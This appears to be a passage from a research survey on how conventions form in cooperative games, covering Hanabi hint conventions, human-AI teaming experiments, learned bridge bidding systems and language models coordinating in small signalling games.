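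The player then works out whether the hint means "play" or "save". A save hint can focus only on the chop, since that is the card the player would discard next. Players can save a 5 or a 2 by naming its number, though a 2 qualifies only if nobody can see the other copy. They can save the last copy of any other card the team needs by naming either its number or its colour. In all other cases, the hint means that the focus is playable.

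Suppose the red stack is at 1, one red 4 is in the discard pile, and Bob sees no other red cards. His five cards, from newest to oldest, are in slots 1 to 5, and none has a hint yet. Alice tells him that slots 2 and 4 are red. Setting finesses aside, he reasons as follows:

1. The hint does not point to his chop, slot 5, so the focus is slot 2, the newer of the two red cards.
2. Only the chop can receive a save hint, so this is a play hint, and slot 2 is the red 2.
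3. Players avoid hinting cards that the team will never play. Slot 4 is therefore not a red 1 or the other red 2, and must be the red 3, 4 or 5.

Two of the eight unseen red cards are playable, so under the rules alone, the card in slot 2 has only a 25% chance of being one of them.

Now suppose the two red cards are in slots 2 and 5. Taken literally, the clue still leaves a 25% chance that slot 2 is playable, but the focus moves to slot 5. That card is either the red 2, which Bob should play, or the last red 4, which he should keep. (Alice would have saved a red 5 by naming its number.) Bob keeps slot 5 until he knows more, and he no longer has a reason to play slot 2.

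Other communities read such hints differently. In the Board Game Arena forum thread *can there be a way for beginners to learn how to play*, one player recommends the H-Group's guide but warns that players on Board Game Arena do not apply the chop rule to colour hints. An agent that learned one community's conventions could therefore misread another's hints.

### How the system grows, and when experts depart from it

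The H-Group sorts its conventions into levels, and later ones often give meaning to departures from earlier ones. In a bluff, for example, Alice hints a card of Cathy's that is one step away from being playable. Bob thinks Alice is relying on a finesse, so he plays his newest unhinted card. That card is playable but does not connect to Cathy's, which reveals the bluff. The group allows a bluff only if Bob would have played the card without knowing that bluffs exist. A bluff therefore depends on the finesse, which depends on the plain play hint.

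The order of play can carry a message in the same way. Players agree on an order for playing several 1s, so a player who skips one tells the next player to protect the chop.

Players learn the system gradually. H-Group's *How to Join Games* describes a community of about 100 people where volunteers teach beginners, and experts are usually willing to play without the advanced conventions. After every game, the players review each turn together to find the best move.

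Before learning the system, Evan Chen played with friends who used only a few rough conventions and rarely got a perfect score. In a 2023 blog post, Chen reported that players who had reached only the second of the system's 25 levels could get a perfect score more than half the time if they made few mistakes. Another player replied that even experts find it hard to do so consistently. In about 200 games with the full system and some extra conventions, the best players had perfect scores 80% to 83% of the time, and a team of three barely reached 90%. Ataraxos, the strongest learned program, gets perfect scores in 89.9% of three-player games, so the best human teams may be about as good, though the human sample is small.

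H-Group's *Intro & Warning* describes the conventions as defaults, not fixed rules. It also warns beginners against rushing to the higher levels, because the mistakes they make often outweigh the extra efficiency. Chen gives several reasons why experts depart from the standard move. In harder variants, the team has too few hints for conventional play and has to take risks. An efficient hint may get cards played too slowly, or a simpler hint may make the next discards safer. A clever hint can also lose the game if the partner does not understand it. Strong teams therefore depend on knowing one another's judgement, which the written conventions cannot supply.

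### Two experiments with human partners

Hu and colleagues tested their Other-Play method with 20 members of a board game club. The method trains agents to avoid conventions based on particular colours. The participants knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a bot trained by ordinary self-play, in random order, and received no information about either. To reduce the effect of luck, two people played each deck, one with each bot.

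People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. The Other-Play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. The teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. The point averages include cards played before a loss. If lost games counted as zero, the averages would be at most 13.75 and 3.75.

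This difference was hard to predict from cross-play scores. The self-play bot averaged 20.99 points with agents trained from other random seeds, about a point less than the 22.07 that Other-Play agents of the same kind averaged with one another. With people, the gap was 6.6 points. The self-play bot and the agents from other seeds evidently shared habits that the club members did not have.

The result does not show that the Other-Play bot used human conventions. Hu and colleagues observe that one Other-Play agent habitually follows a colour hint with a rank hint, which is unusual among experienced players but easy to understand. A bot can therefore cooperate with people by giving hints they can act on from the literal content alone.

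Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, the hand-coded bot that reasons about what everyone publicly knows. Each of the 29 participants played a practice game and then three games with each partner. The researchers varied the order and did not tell participants which partner they had. After each game and again at the end, participants rated the partners on measures such as teamwork, trust and how well they understood the partner's intentions.

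The scores did not differ significantly between the partners (*p* = 0.71), but the ratings did. In the final survey, participants preferred SmartBot on every question except the one about mental workload. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. One participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

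The lack of a significant difference in scores does not show that the partners were equally good. The researchers did not control the decks, and one participant's totals with the two partners differed by 57 points out of a possible 75. With only 29 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Was it the conventions?

The 19 participants who rated themselves as more experienced judged Other-Play much more harshly than the ten novices did, while both groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Shared conventions would help explain this difference, since experienced players have more conventions for a partner to violate. After Other-Play ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

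But experts are also better at spotting ordinary blunders, and SmartBot and Other-Play differ in much more than their conventions. SmartBot follows fixed rules, so a person can learn to predict it. Other-Play trained with partners that were trained the same way, and Siu and colleagues point out that people do not learn the game like that. A person might prefer SmartBot because it makes fewer baffling mistakes, even if neither bot interprets the person's hints very well.

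Scores were also higher in the participants' second set of three games than in their first, whichever partner came first. Some of a team's success therefore came from the person adapting to the game or the partner, and a single average score does not separate this adaptation from conventions the person and partner shared from the start.

A more direct test would pair every participant with the same learned agent and give half of them a short description of what its hints mean. The agent's skill and predictability would then be the same for both groups. If the informed group scored higher, unfamiliar conventions must have been part of the problem.

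### Stand-ins for human players

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2; Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) replaced human partners with four trained stand-ins, two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

The researchers first trained networks to imitate the moves in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from Hanab Live, all played with H-Group conventions. When the networks played with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games. Networks trained by imitation tend to play badly in positions that their human examples do not cover.

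The researchers then improved the networks through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitation. Training minimised

(1 − λ) × *L* + λ × *D*(π_imitation ‖ π_stand-in),

where *L* is the usual training loss of independent PPO and *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the stand-in's action probabilities differ from the imitation's. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the stand-in must keep to human habits. After this training, the stand-ins lost all their lives in fewer than 1% of games. Their average scores with copies of themselves were 22.55 and 22.97 points with two players and 20.88 and 21.21 with three.

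The two-player stand-ins predicted 63% of the moves in human games that they had not trained on, compared with 66% and 71% for the imitations they started from. They gave hints about as often as people did and had a similar amount of information about the cards they played. These checks suggest broadly human play, but a stand-in could pass them without handling rare conventions such as the finesse correctly. Researchers could test for such conventions by measuring the stand-ins' convention gap after a hint to a different card, where human pairs have a particularly large gap. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check would be to have people play with the stand-ins.

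To prevent training on the stand-ins, the researchers keep them on a server and limit each registered agent to 1,000 games. They also released 3,079 human games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, so that developers could try to learn human conventions from a small sample.

The table shows average scores with the stand-ins, counting lost games as zero, as published in June 2025. (DeepSeek-R1, a language model, also took part, with and without a description of the H-Group's conventions, and its results belong with those of other language models.)

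| Agent | Human games used in training | Two players, mean (median) | Three players, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins together | all | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |
| Trained as partner to an imitation | all | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |
| OBL level 4 | none | 21.04 (22) | – |
| Trained as partner to an imitation | released set | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
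| Other-Play | none | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Made with the stand-ins' recipe | released set | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Independent PPO | none | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| Imitation alone | released set | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |

Fictitious co-play trains one agent to work with many others, in this case 36 self-play agents at four stages of their training. It scored better than ordinary self-play with independent PPO but far below OBL. With two players, Other-Play had a median of 19 but a mean of 13.91, which suggests that many games went well while a large minority ended in a loss.

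### What compatibility with the stand-ins shows

OBL's score of 21.04 is remarkable for an agent that never trained on human games. Higher-level OBL agents and people both tend to play a card after a colour hint to it, so shared conventions probably help. But the score is close to the 20.92 points that first-level OBL agents score together without conventions, so the stand-ins may simply be good at using clear literal hints. Testing all four levels of OBL with the same stand-ins would help separate these explanations. If conventions are responsible, the scores should rise as OBL's conventions become more like the H-Group's.

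Agents trained as partners to an imitation of human players give more direct evidence of what human examples contribute. In two-player games, this method averaged 19.41 points using the released games and 22.59 using the full collection, almost as much as the stand-ins score together. Training can evidently produce a policy that works with H-Group conventions if it has a good enough model of someone who follows them. However, the 22.59 may overstate how well the method works, because the stand-ins came from the same collection.

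An agent can learn to work with human conventions without learning to choose the moves that people would choose. The benchmark also tests how well agents predict human moves, using a cross-entropy loss that is lower for better predictions. The imitation agent trained on the released games had a loss of 0.86, the lowest among agents limited to that set, but averaged only 2.12 points with the two-player stand-ins. The agent trained to partner such an imitation averaged 19.41 points, even though its loss was 10.82, far worse than if it had guessed evenly among all 20 actions.

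### Giving a learner the conventions

*Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi* (Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman, 2024) adds basic H-Group conventions to the list of actions an agent can choose. It uses Rainbow, a program that Bard and colleagues tested in 2019 and that has no memory of earlier turns.

Each convention has two parts, one for the player who starts it and one for the player who completes it. Suppose a hint to two cards means that the newer one is playable:

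1. When Bob's hand contains two red cards and the newer one is playable, the software offers Alice the extra action "start this convention".
2. If she chooses it, the software turns it into an ordinary red hint. Bob does not see which action she chose.
3. On Bob's turn, the software recognises that the hint fits the convention and offers him the action "complete this convention".
4. If he chooses it, the software plays the newer card.

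The agents can always choose ordinary actions instead, so they still have to learn when each convention is useful. After training, they chose conventions about 70% of the time. The meaning of each convention, however, is explicitly encoded in the sense used here, because a programmer specified both the signal and the response.

| | Two players | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Rainbow, self-play | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
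| Rainbow with conventions, self-play | 20.65 | 20.32 | 20.09 | 19.05 |
| Rainbow with conventions, cross-play | 17.02 | 18.60 | 18.56 | 17.69 |

The self-play score hardly changed with two players but rose by 3.79 points with five. One reason may be that the researchers' versions of the finesse and the prompt need at least three players. In a prompt, a player plays a previously hinted card to fill a gap. Training was also faster, by roughly ten times with five players.

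Bredell and colleagues also report that two-player cross-play rose from 2.91 points for plain Rainbow to 17.02 with conventions, but the comparison is misleading because the agents had different kinds of partners. Bard and colleagues got the 2.91 by pairing their one Rainbow agent with ACHA agents, which learned by a different method, while the 17.02 comes from Rainbow agents paired with each other. When Canaan and colleagues paired separately trained plain Rainbow agents, they averaged 18.8 points, so there is no clear evidence that the added conventions improved two-player cross-play.

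The cross-play scores with more players are more encouraging, since the agents lost less than two points when they changed partners. But Bredell and colleagues give no matching scores for plain Rainbow, and they report the combination of agents that did best out of ten training runs. A shared list also doesn't guarantee agreement, because agents from separate runs can favour different conventions from the list and still develop private meanings for ordinary actions.

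### Did learning miss these conventions or only find them slowly?

With two players, plain Rainbow eventually scored as well as Rainbow with added conventions, so the conventions sped up training without raising the final score. Plain Rainbow may have learned the same conventions or others that worked equally well.

With five players, plain Rainbow did not find, within the 100 million turns that Bard and colleagues allowed, a protocol as good as the one it could build from the H-Group's conventions. More training or a memory of earlier turns might have narrowed the gap. Even with the conventions available as actions, the agents struggled to learn some of them, including the chop. Bredell and colleagues attribute this to the agents' lack of memory, since the benefit of protecting a card may come many turns later.

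Other programs can learn much better protocols from the score than Rainbow does. With five players and no human conventions, Independent PPO averages 24.09 points, about five more than Rainbow achieves with those conventions. The scores do not show whether the better protocols include anything like a finesse.

The extra actions also give the agent help beyond the convention itself. The software checks that the right card is playable before offering "start this convention", and it interprets the hint before offering "complete this convention". Plain Rainbow has to learn both skills. Some of the gain may come from this help rather than from the particular conventions that people chose.

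To find out, researchers could give Rainbow equally detailed actions based on a different code, such as one in which the older of two hinted cards is playable. They could also train an agent with the H-Group actions, transfer its behaviour to a network that has only the ordinary actions, and continue training that network on the score. If the conventions survived and the score stayed high, the network could represent them and had no incentive to abandon them, so plain Rainbow's original problem would have been finding them.

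## Bridge bidding: learned systems against human ones

Contract bridge is a harder test than Hanabi of whether training on the score can produce conventions, because a bid, unlike a Hanabi hint, does not state a fact about anyone's cards.

Four players form two partnerships, and each player holds 13 cards that nobody else can see. Before playing the cards, they hold an auction. A bid names a number from 1 to 7 and a trump suit (or no trump, written NT), and commits the bidder's side to winning six tricks plus that number, out of 13. A bid of 2♣ ("two clubs") is an offer to win eight tricks with clubs as trumps. Each bid must be higher than the last, though players may also pass, and the final bid becomes the contract. High contracts earn large bonuses if they succeed and lose points if they fail. Partners have to describe their hands in a few rising bids, any of which could become the contract.

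Many bids are natural, meaning a player names a suit because they hold several cards in it. A partner could guess this without an agreement, since naming a suit you don't have risks making it trumps. Artificial bids have meanings unrelated to the suit they name, so the partner has to know the convention.

### One artificial bid

Players measure the strength of a hand in points, counting 4 for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. An average hand has 10. In Standard American Yellow Card (SAYC), a common system for casual partnerships, an opening bid of 2♣ shows at least 22 points, regardless of how many clubs the bidder holds. The bidder's partner can't safely pass, even with a very weak hand, because the pair might then have to play with clubs as trumps while holding very few of them.

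Suppose a pair decides that 2♣ should show an ordinary hand with long clubs instead of a very strong hand. Very strong hands now need another opening. If the pair opens 2♥ with very strong hands that have long hearts, it can no longer use 2♥ for a weak hand with six hearts, as SAYC does. If it opens all strong hands with 1♣, as the Precision system does from about 16 points, 1♣ no longer shows clubs. A 1♥ opening also changes meaning, because the partner can infer that the hand was too weak for 1♣.

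### A system learned without opponents

Yeh and Lin (2016), in *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on 100,000 random deals in which the opponents always passed. The program received one player's cards and the bids so far, with no human bidding system or point count. They measured its results in International Match Points (IMPs), which convert a difference in bridge scores to a scale from 0 to 24, roughly in proportion to the square root of the difference.

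On 20,000 new deals, the program's contracts scored an average of 2.70 IMPs below the best contract available. WBridge5, a hand-coded program that has won several computer championships, averaged 3.00 IMPs below.

The bidding system in *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (Rong, Qin and An, 2019) skipped the card play, like the other learned bidders described here. Instead, software calculated how many tricks each side would win if everyone played perfectly with all the cards in view. Rong, Qin and An compared this calculation with about a million games between experts. It gave the exact number of tricks in 55% of them and was within one trick in over 90%.

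Yeh, Hsieh and Lin acknowledge in the journal version of *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the comparison with WBridge5 is not entirely fair, because WBridge5 reserves some bids for obstructing opponents. But weak openings such as SAYC's 2♥ probably explain little of the difference. When Yeh and Lin made their program use SAYC openings and learn only the later bids, its average cost was 2.80 with the weak openings and 2.78 without them.

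The openings it learned for itself were mostly artificial. The table compares them with SAYC and with a program that Tian, Gong and Jiang later trained against active opponents. A balanced hand has its cards spread fairly evenly across the suits.

| Opening | SAYC | Yeh and Lin | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1♣ | 12+ points, 3+ clubs | 11+ points | 10+ points |
| 1♦ | 12+ points, 3+ diamonds | 10+ points, 5+ hearts | 8–18 points, under 4 hearts and under 4 spades |
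| 1♥ | 12+ points, 5+ hearts | 12+ points, 5+ spades | 4–16 points, 4–6 hearts |
| 1♠ | 12+ points, 5+ spades | 16+ points, balanced | 4–16 points, 4–6 spades |
| 1NT | 15–17 points, balanced | 12+ points, 6+ diamonds | 12–17 points, balanced |
| 2♣ | 22+ points | not used | 6–13 points, 5+ clubs |
| 2♥ | 5–11 points, 6+ hearts | 18+ points, 5–6 spades | 8–15 points, 5+ hearts |

Yeh and Lin's program shows hearts with 1♦, spades with 1♥, a balanced hand with 1♠ and diamonds with 1NT. SAYC uses the same four bids for roughly the same four meanings, but matches each meaning to a different bid. Moving only one of the SAYC meanings would have put two types of hand on the same opening and left another opening with none.

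These bids are good evidence of a learned convention. A player who opens 1♦ with five hearts and few diamonds gets a terrible contract if the partner passes, so the bid makes sense only if the partner understands it. In a related experiment, the researchers had the network estimate the partner's hand. In one auction, the first player passed and later bid 2♠ with five spades, two hearts and 5 points, and the partner's estimates were 5.1, 2.3 and 5.0. An estimate in another auction was less accurate: the partner expected three diamonds when the first player had five.

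Other learned systems give the same bids different meanings. An earlier program by Ho and Lin, which Yeh and colleagues include in their comparison, used 1♣ to show four to six hearts and 1♥ to show a hand with no long suit.

Yeh and colleagues also had their program use the openings of a human system for some of its training. Its own openings then came to resemble that system's. For example, after training with SAYC, it opened 1♥ to show hearts. When the program followed a human system on a tenth of the training deals, it lost an average of 2.71 to 2.75 IMPs, depending on the system. Evidently, very different bridge systems can work almost equally well, and a program's early experience can determine which one it learns.

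As in Hanabi, random exploration made signals harder to learn. With up to five bids per auction, the average loss was 3.00 IMPs when the program chose 10% of its bids at random during training, and 2.79 when it did no deliberate exploration. A method that favoured promising bids the program had seldom tried reduced the loss to 2.74.

### Results against WBridge5

In team bridge, two tables play the same deal, or board. Each team sits North-South at one table and East-West at the other, so neither team benefits from better cards. The result is the difference between the two scores, converted to International Match Points (IMPs). *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (Tian, Gong and Jiang, 2020) reports that researchers consider a lead of 0.1 IMPs per board significant in computer bridge. A top professional team leads an advanced amateur team by about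 1.5 IMPs per board.

The table gives results against WBridge5, with standard errors where the researchers report them. "Nothing" means that training used no human or hand-coded bidding.

| Bidder | Training began with | Boards | IMPs per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, 2019 | nothing | 64 | +0.41 |
| Tian and colleagues, before joint search | nothing | 1,000 | +0.29 ± 0.22 |
| Tian and colleagues, with joint search | nothing | 1,000 | +0.63 ± 0.22 |
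| Kita and colleagues, 2024 | nothing | – | −0.64 |
| Rong and colleagues, 2019 | expert games | 64 | +0.25 |
| Lockhart and colleagues, 2020 | WBridge5's bidding | 10,000 | +0.85 ± 0.05 |
| Kita and colleagues, 2024 | WBridge5's bidding | – | +1.24 |

Only the first four rows bear directly on whether conventions can arise without human examples. Gong, Jiang and Tian trained their bidder by large-scale self-play, but their comparison covered only 64 boards, too few to be reliable. If results varied from board to board as much as in Tian and colleagues' test, the standard error would be about 0.9 IMPs.

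Tian and colleagues started with a similar self-play bidder and addressed the problem that neither partner gains by changing a convention alone. On a small share of training deals, the software paused the auction and tried different combinations of one player's bid and the partner's reply. It estimated the value of each combination by completing the auction several times, then added the best one to the training data.

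The researchers compared three ways of continuing the training by testing the resulting bidders against ten separately trained ones. Further self-play gave a lead of 0.27 IMPs per board, searching over one player's bids gave 0.37, and joint search gave 0.66. Having both partners explore at random at the same time made the bidder worse, so the benefit of joint search came from evaluating combinations of their bids.

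The researchers also tested joint search on a simpler task, in which one player uses seven binary signals to tell another which of 128 numbers to guess. Joint search raised the success rate of an existing method from 85% to 100%. BAD, which computes a shared belief after each action, averaged 29%. Joint search therefore seems to help players agree on a code in general.

### Starting from an existing system

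Rong and colleagues trained one network to estimate the partner's cards and another to choose bids, using about a million expert games. After self-play, the networks beat their earlier versions by 2.29 IMPs per board. Much of the convention system could still have come from the experts.

In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020) first trained a network to imitate WBridge5, which was using SAYC. The network predicted 93.9% of WBridge5's bids. The researchers then used search to find better bids and trained the network on the results. One version trained with a copy of itself as partner. The other trained with the original imitation network, so search penalised innovations that the imitation network misunderstood.

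| Lockhart and colleagues' networks, without search during the test | As a pair against WBridge5 | Replacing one WBridge5 player in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Trained with the imitation | +0.36 | +0.28 |
| Trained with its own copy | +0.57 | +0.11 |

Training with a copy produced the better pair, but the resulting bidder was the worse of the two trained versions as a partner for WBridge5. Both versions were nevertheless better partners for WBridge5 than another copy of WBridge5. So a bidder that starts with a human system can still develop habits that work best with a copy of itself. These habits may be judgments about how far to go when each partner expects the other to bid boldly, rather than new signals.

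The researchers also tested the version trained with the imitation as a partner for a human expert, who was one of the paper's authors. Over 32 deals, it did better than WBridge5 by 0.97 IMPs per deal, with a standard error of 0.76, so the lead could easily be chance. The expert reviewed the hands and found that the agent followed SAYC and differed from WBridge5 in judgement rather than system. It also preferred simple auctions, which leave less room for partners to interpret a bid differently.

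*A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (Kita, Koyamada and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest result, which came from combining imitation of WBridge5 with self-play. According to its code page, *brl* by sotetsuk, imitation alone lost to WBridge5 by 0.56 IMPs per board, and adding self-play turned this into a lead of 0.88. Including earlier versions of the network as opponents raised the lead to 1.24. Self-play from scratch lost by 0.64, although the example settings give it twice as many training steps.

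Existing conventions clearly helped Kita and colleagues' program, perhaps both by giving the partners a working system and by preparing the network for WBridge5's bids. In training, a network that started from nothing would have met only opponents using its own system, so its loss doesn't show that its partners failed to understand each other. Yeh and Lin's test avoids this problem because the opponents never bid.

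A newer approach has language models write and revise the playing programs. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one resulting rule rewarded bids in a suit without setting an upper limit. A bid gives the partner information, but the team may also have to fulfil it. The auctions rose to contracts for all 13 tricks, which the team failed to make. Even when the program looked ahead before bidding, it lost to WBridge5 by more than 5,000 points per board.

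### Opponents who misread the bids

A bidding system has to work while opponents try to disrupt it. A player with a weak hand may open high so that the other side has less room to exchange information. Tian and colleagues explain that 2♥ originally showed a very strong hand with hearts, but players now use it for weak hands, partly because these are more common.

Yeh and Lin's program, whose opponents always passed, had no weak openings. Tian and colleagues' program faced active opponents and sometimes opened 1♥ or 1♠ with as few as 4 points. The active opponents are a likely reason for these weak openings, although the programs differ in other ways too. Tian and colleagues call their program's system "semi-natural" because most of its openings show the suit they name.

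Opponents also make a high score harder to interpret. A private code helps a Hanabi team only if its own members understand it, but in bridge it can also help if opponents misinterpret it. Lockhart and colleagues point out that earlier bidders may have gained points because WBridge5 misinterpreted their unfamiliar conventions.

To check whether their bidder was exploiting WBridge5's weaknesses, they looked at the roughly 20% of deals on which one side never bid in any of the tests. The pair trained together still led by 0.37 IMPs per deal. A similar check on Tian and colleagues' bidder would show how much of its +0.63 came from better communication. WBridge5's bids may also confuse a bidder trained from scratch, which gets no explanation of WBridge5's conventions.

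### Agreements that a network cannot readily state

In a real match, the rules forbid a pair to keep its conventions secret. Lockhart and colleagues describe how tournament players disclose their agreements in advance and during the auction, and how organisers restrict which agreements they may use. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) treats undisclosed signals between partners as a form of cheating. The experiments with learned bidders did not apply the disclosure rules, although a bidder that keeps to SAYC can largely meet them with the system's published description.

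A bidder trained from scratch comes with no written description of its system. Researchers can build a table of opening bids by recording the hands on which it makes each one, but there are about 10⁴⁷ possible auctions, and a later bid can mean something different in each. Rong and colleagues did not translate their network into a convention that people could use, and left that for future work.

A network could disclose its agreements through examples instead. Lockhart and colleagues' search already deals random hands to the other players and tends to keep the hands with which the networks would have made the observed bids. The same procedure could give opponents sample hands for any bid they asked about. A team could also disclose its agreements in advance by giving opponents a copy of the network to practise against. If the team kept its lead after that practice, secrecy could not explain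 the lead.

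## Language models as players

Most of the learned policies described so far started from random play and improved by playing the game. A large language model learns mainly by predicting text, and it can play Hanabi from a description of the position in a prompt, without training on the game's score. But its training text may include the H-Group's website, Hanabi forums and guides to bridge bidding. If the model uses a finesse, it may therefore be using a convention that many people explained in that text, even though nobody programmed it in.

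A model that protects a partner's 5 by naming the card's number, as the H-Group does, may be recalling the rule from a guide or following a rule stated in the prompt. It may also have worked the rule out with its partner, after seeing how the partner responded to earlier hints. The move looks the same in all three cases, but only the last resembles learning a convention from the score.

### Small games with separate partners

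Hanabi requires so many skills that a bad score is hard to interpret. Hayler and colleagues therefore used nine small games, most of them built around a single coordination problem. They tested two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules, its role and what it has seen, and chooses one action at a time. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that plays every role. The researchers prompted the agents to aim for high scores with separately developed partners.

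The table shows average scores for programs written by five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. The safe score is what a team can earn without a shared code.

| Game | Program with itself | With another program by the same model | With a program by a different model | Safe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 | 50 |
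| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | 73.40 | 54.76 | 51.21 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |

In Cat and Dog, Gemini's programs averaged 10.00 with one another but −1.63 with other models' programs. Claude's programs averaged −7.50 even with one another, although that figure comes from only three pairs. Many programs put the animals and the signals in order and matched them up, but the order of the signals varied. Some put "on" first and matched it with the cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which matched the cat with "off".

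Tiny Hanabi here means the two-player matrix game that Foerster and colleagues used to test BAD. Its best code uses action A for card 2 and action C for card 1. Alphabetical order suggests the opposite code, A for card 1 and C for card 2, which earns less. Programs that chose different codes scored badly when paired. In the Fixed version, both codes earn the full 10 points. Nearly all the programs chose the alphabetical code there, and they scored more than the safe 8 points even when paired with other models' programs.

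A habit shared by all the models can therefore settle a choice that the rules leave open, which Other-Play and off-belief learning cannot do. The habit presumably comes from their training text. Nobody stated the resulting convention for this game, so it is unwritten in that sense, but the models did not learn it from the score.

### Two "natural" meanings for one light

In one episode of Cat and Dog, two text agents played together, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice and GPT-5.2 as Bob. Alice can show Bob the animal by removing the wall or signal it with the light. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that removing the wall was safe. It still chose to signal, because it reasoned that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 wrote that "light on = dog" was the natural convention, because a light is an active warning. It guessed dog, and the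 team lost 10 points.

Some models had no working code. When Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so no partner could have learned anything from it. Grok averaged −0.75 points even when it played with itself.

The researchers then told the models that their partner was an identical copy, which should have made it easier to rely on a shared code. GPT-5.2 had been removing the wall about 75% of the time. It now did so about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals, as if it shared a convention with its partner when no such convention existed.

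Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall, as first-level OBL agents do. They played much worse when the researchers turned off their written reasoning, so making this safe choice seems to depend on reasoning through the problem. Recalling the solution may still have helped, because Hu and colleagues published it with the game in 2021.

### Names, effort and shared principles

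Hayler and colleagues also changed the wording of Cat and Dog without changing the payoffs. When the signals were a red light and a blue light instead of on and off, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Translating the game into German also changed the models' choices. A policy based only on the rules and payoffs would not have changed. An alphabetical code can reverse in German because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

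More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini's average fell from 3.23 points at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often invented a shared convention. Newer models removed the wall more often as effort increased, but by very different amounts:

| How often Alice removed the wall | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
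| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall much less often than the older GPT-5.2, so a more capable model is not necessarily better at this.

A short statement of principles, which the researchers call a coordination-friendly definition, worked better. Under it, an agent should reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, and should check for this by asking whether an equivalent convention could replace the one it is using. With this text in their prompts, all the pairs of text agents in the Cat and Dog test scored the safe 5 points. Examples of good play in other games did not have the same effect. Like Other-Play, the statement is an agreement about how to choose, and it does not explicitly encode a convention, because it gives no signal a meaning.

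The statement can also prevent useful conventions. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, a ten-round version of Cat and Dog with levers instead of animals, it lowered the text agents' scores from 95.8 (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 82.7 (GPT-5.2) to exactly 50. They took the safe option in every round instead of agreeing on a code. The statement helped code agents in only a few games.

### Working out a code during play

The permuted-signals version of that game comes closest to a test of discovery. Alice sees which of two levers is correct and presses a button marked "apple" or "banana". Bob can't see which button she pressed. He sees only a square or a circle, which Alice can't see. The software randomly decides which button produces which shape and keeps that pairing for all ten rounds.

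In the first round, Bob cannot work out what the square means from any convention in the training text. But if Alice uses her buttons consistently, he can learn everything he needs from the result of his first guess. A team that plays this way scores 100 points over the ten rounds if that guess is correct and 80 if it is wrong, for an average of 90.

When paired with themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 82.0 points as a text agent and GPT-5.2 averaged 77.0. Both scores are well above the safe 50, so the models usually worked out a code during play. They may have known from their training text that one player should stay consistent while the other adapts, but they could not have known the code itself. However, the code is very simple, with only two signals and two meanings.

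Models are worse at forming conventions when they can succeed without one. In the lever game, a team without a code gives up half the available points. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) used a task that doesn't require a code, in which models referred to the same items repeatedly in conversation. People doing this gradually settle on short names, but the paper reports that none of the off-the-shelf models did, and that their messages often grew longer and introduced new words for old items. Further training taught models to shorten their messages while becoming more accurate.

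### Scores in full Hanabi

Early language models were weak Hanabi players. Sudhakar and colleagues got poor results from GPT-4 and much better ones from the later o3-mini. The largest comparison is by Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, who tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies, with ten games for each team size. They used three kinds of prompt:

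- **Watson** gives the current position and what hints have directly told each player.
- **Sherlock** adds the game software's deductions about each card, general strategy advice and instructions to estimate probabilities.
- **Mycroft** leaves out those deductions, and the model has to keep its own notes from turn to turn.

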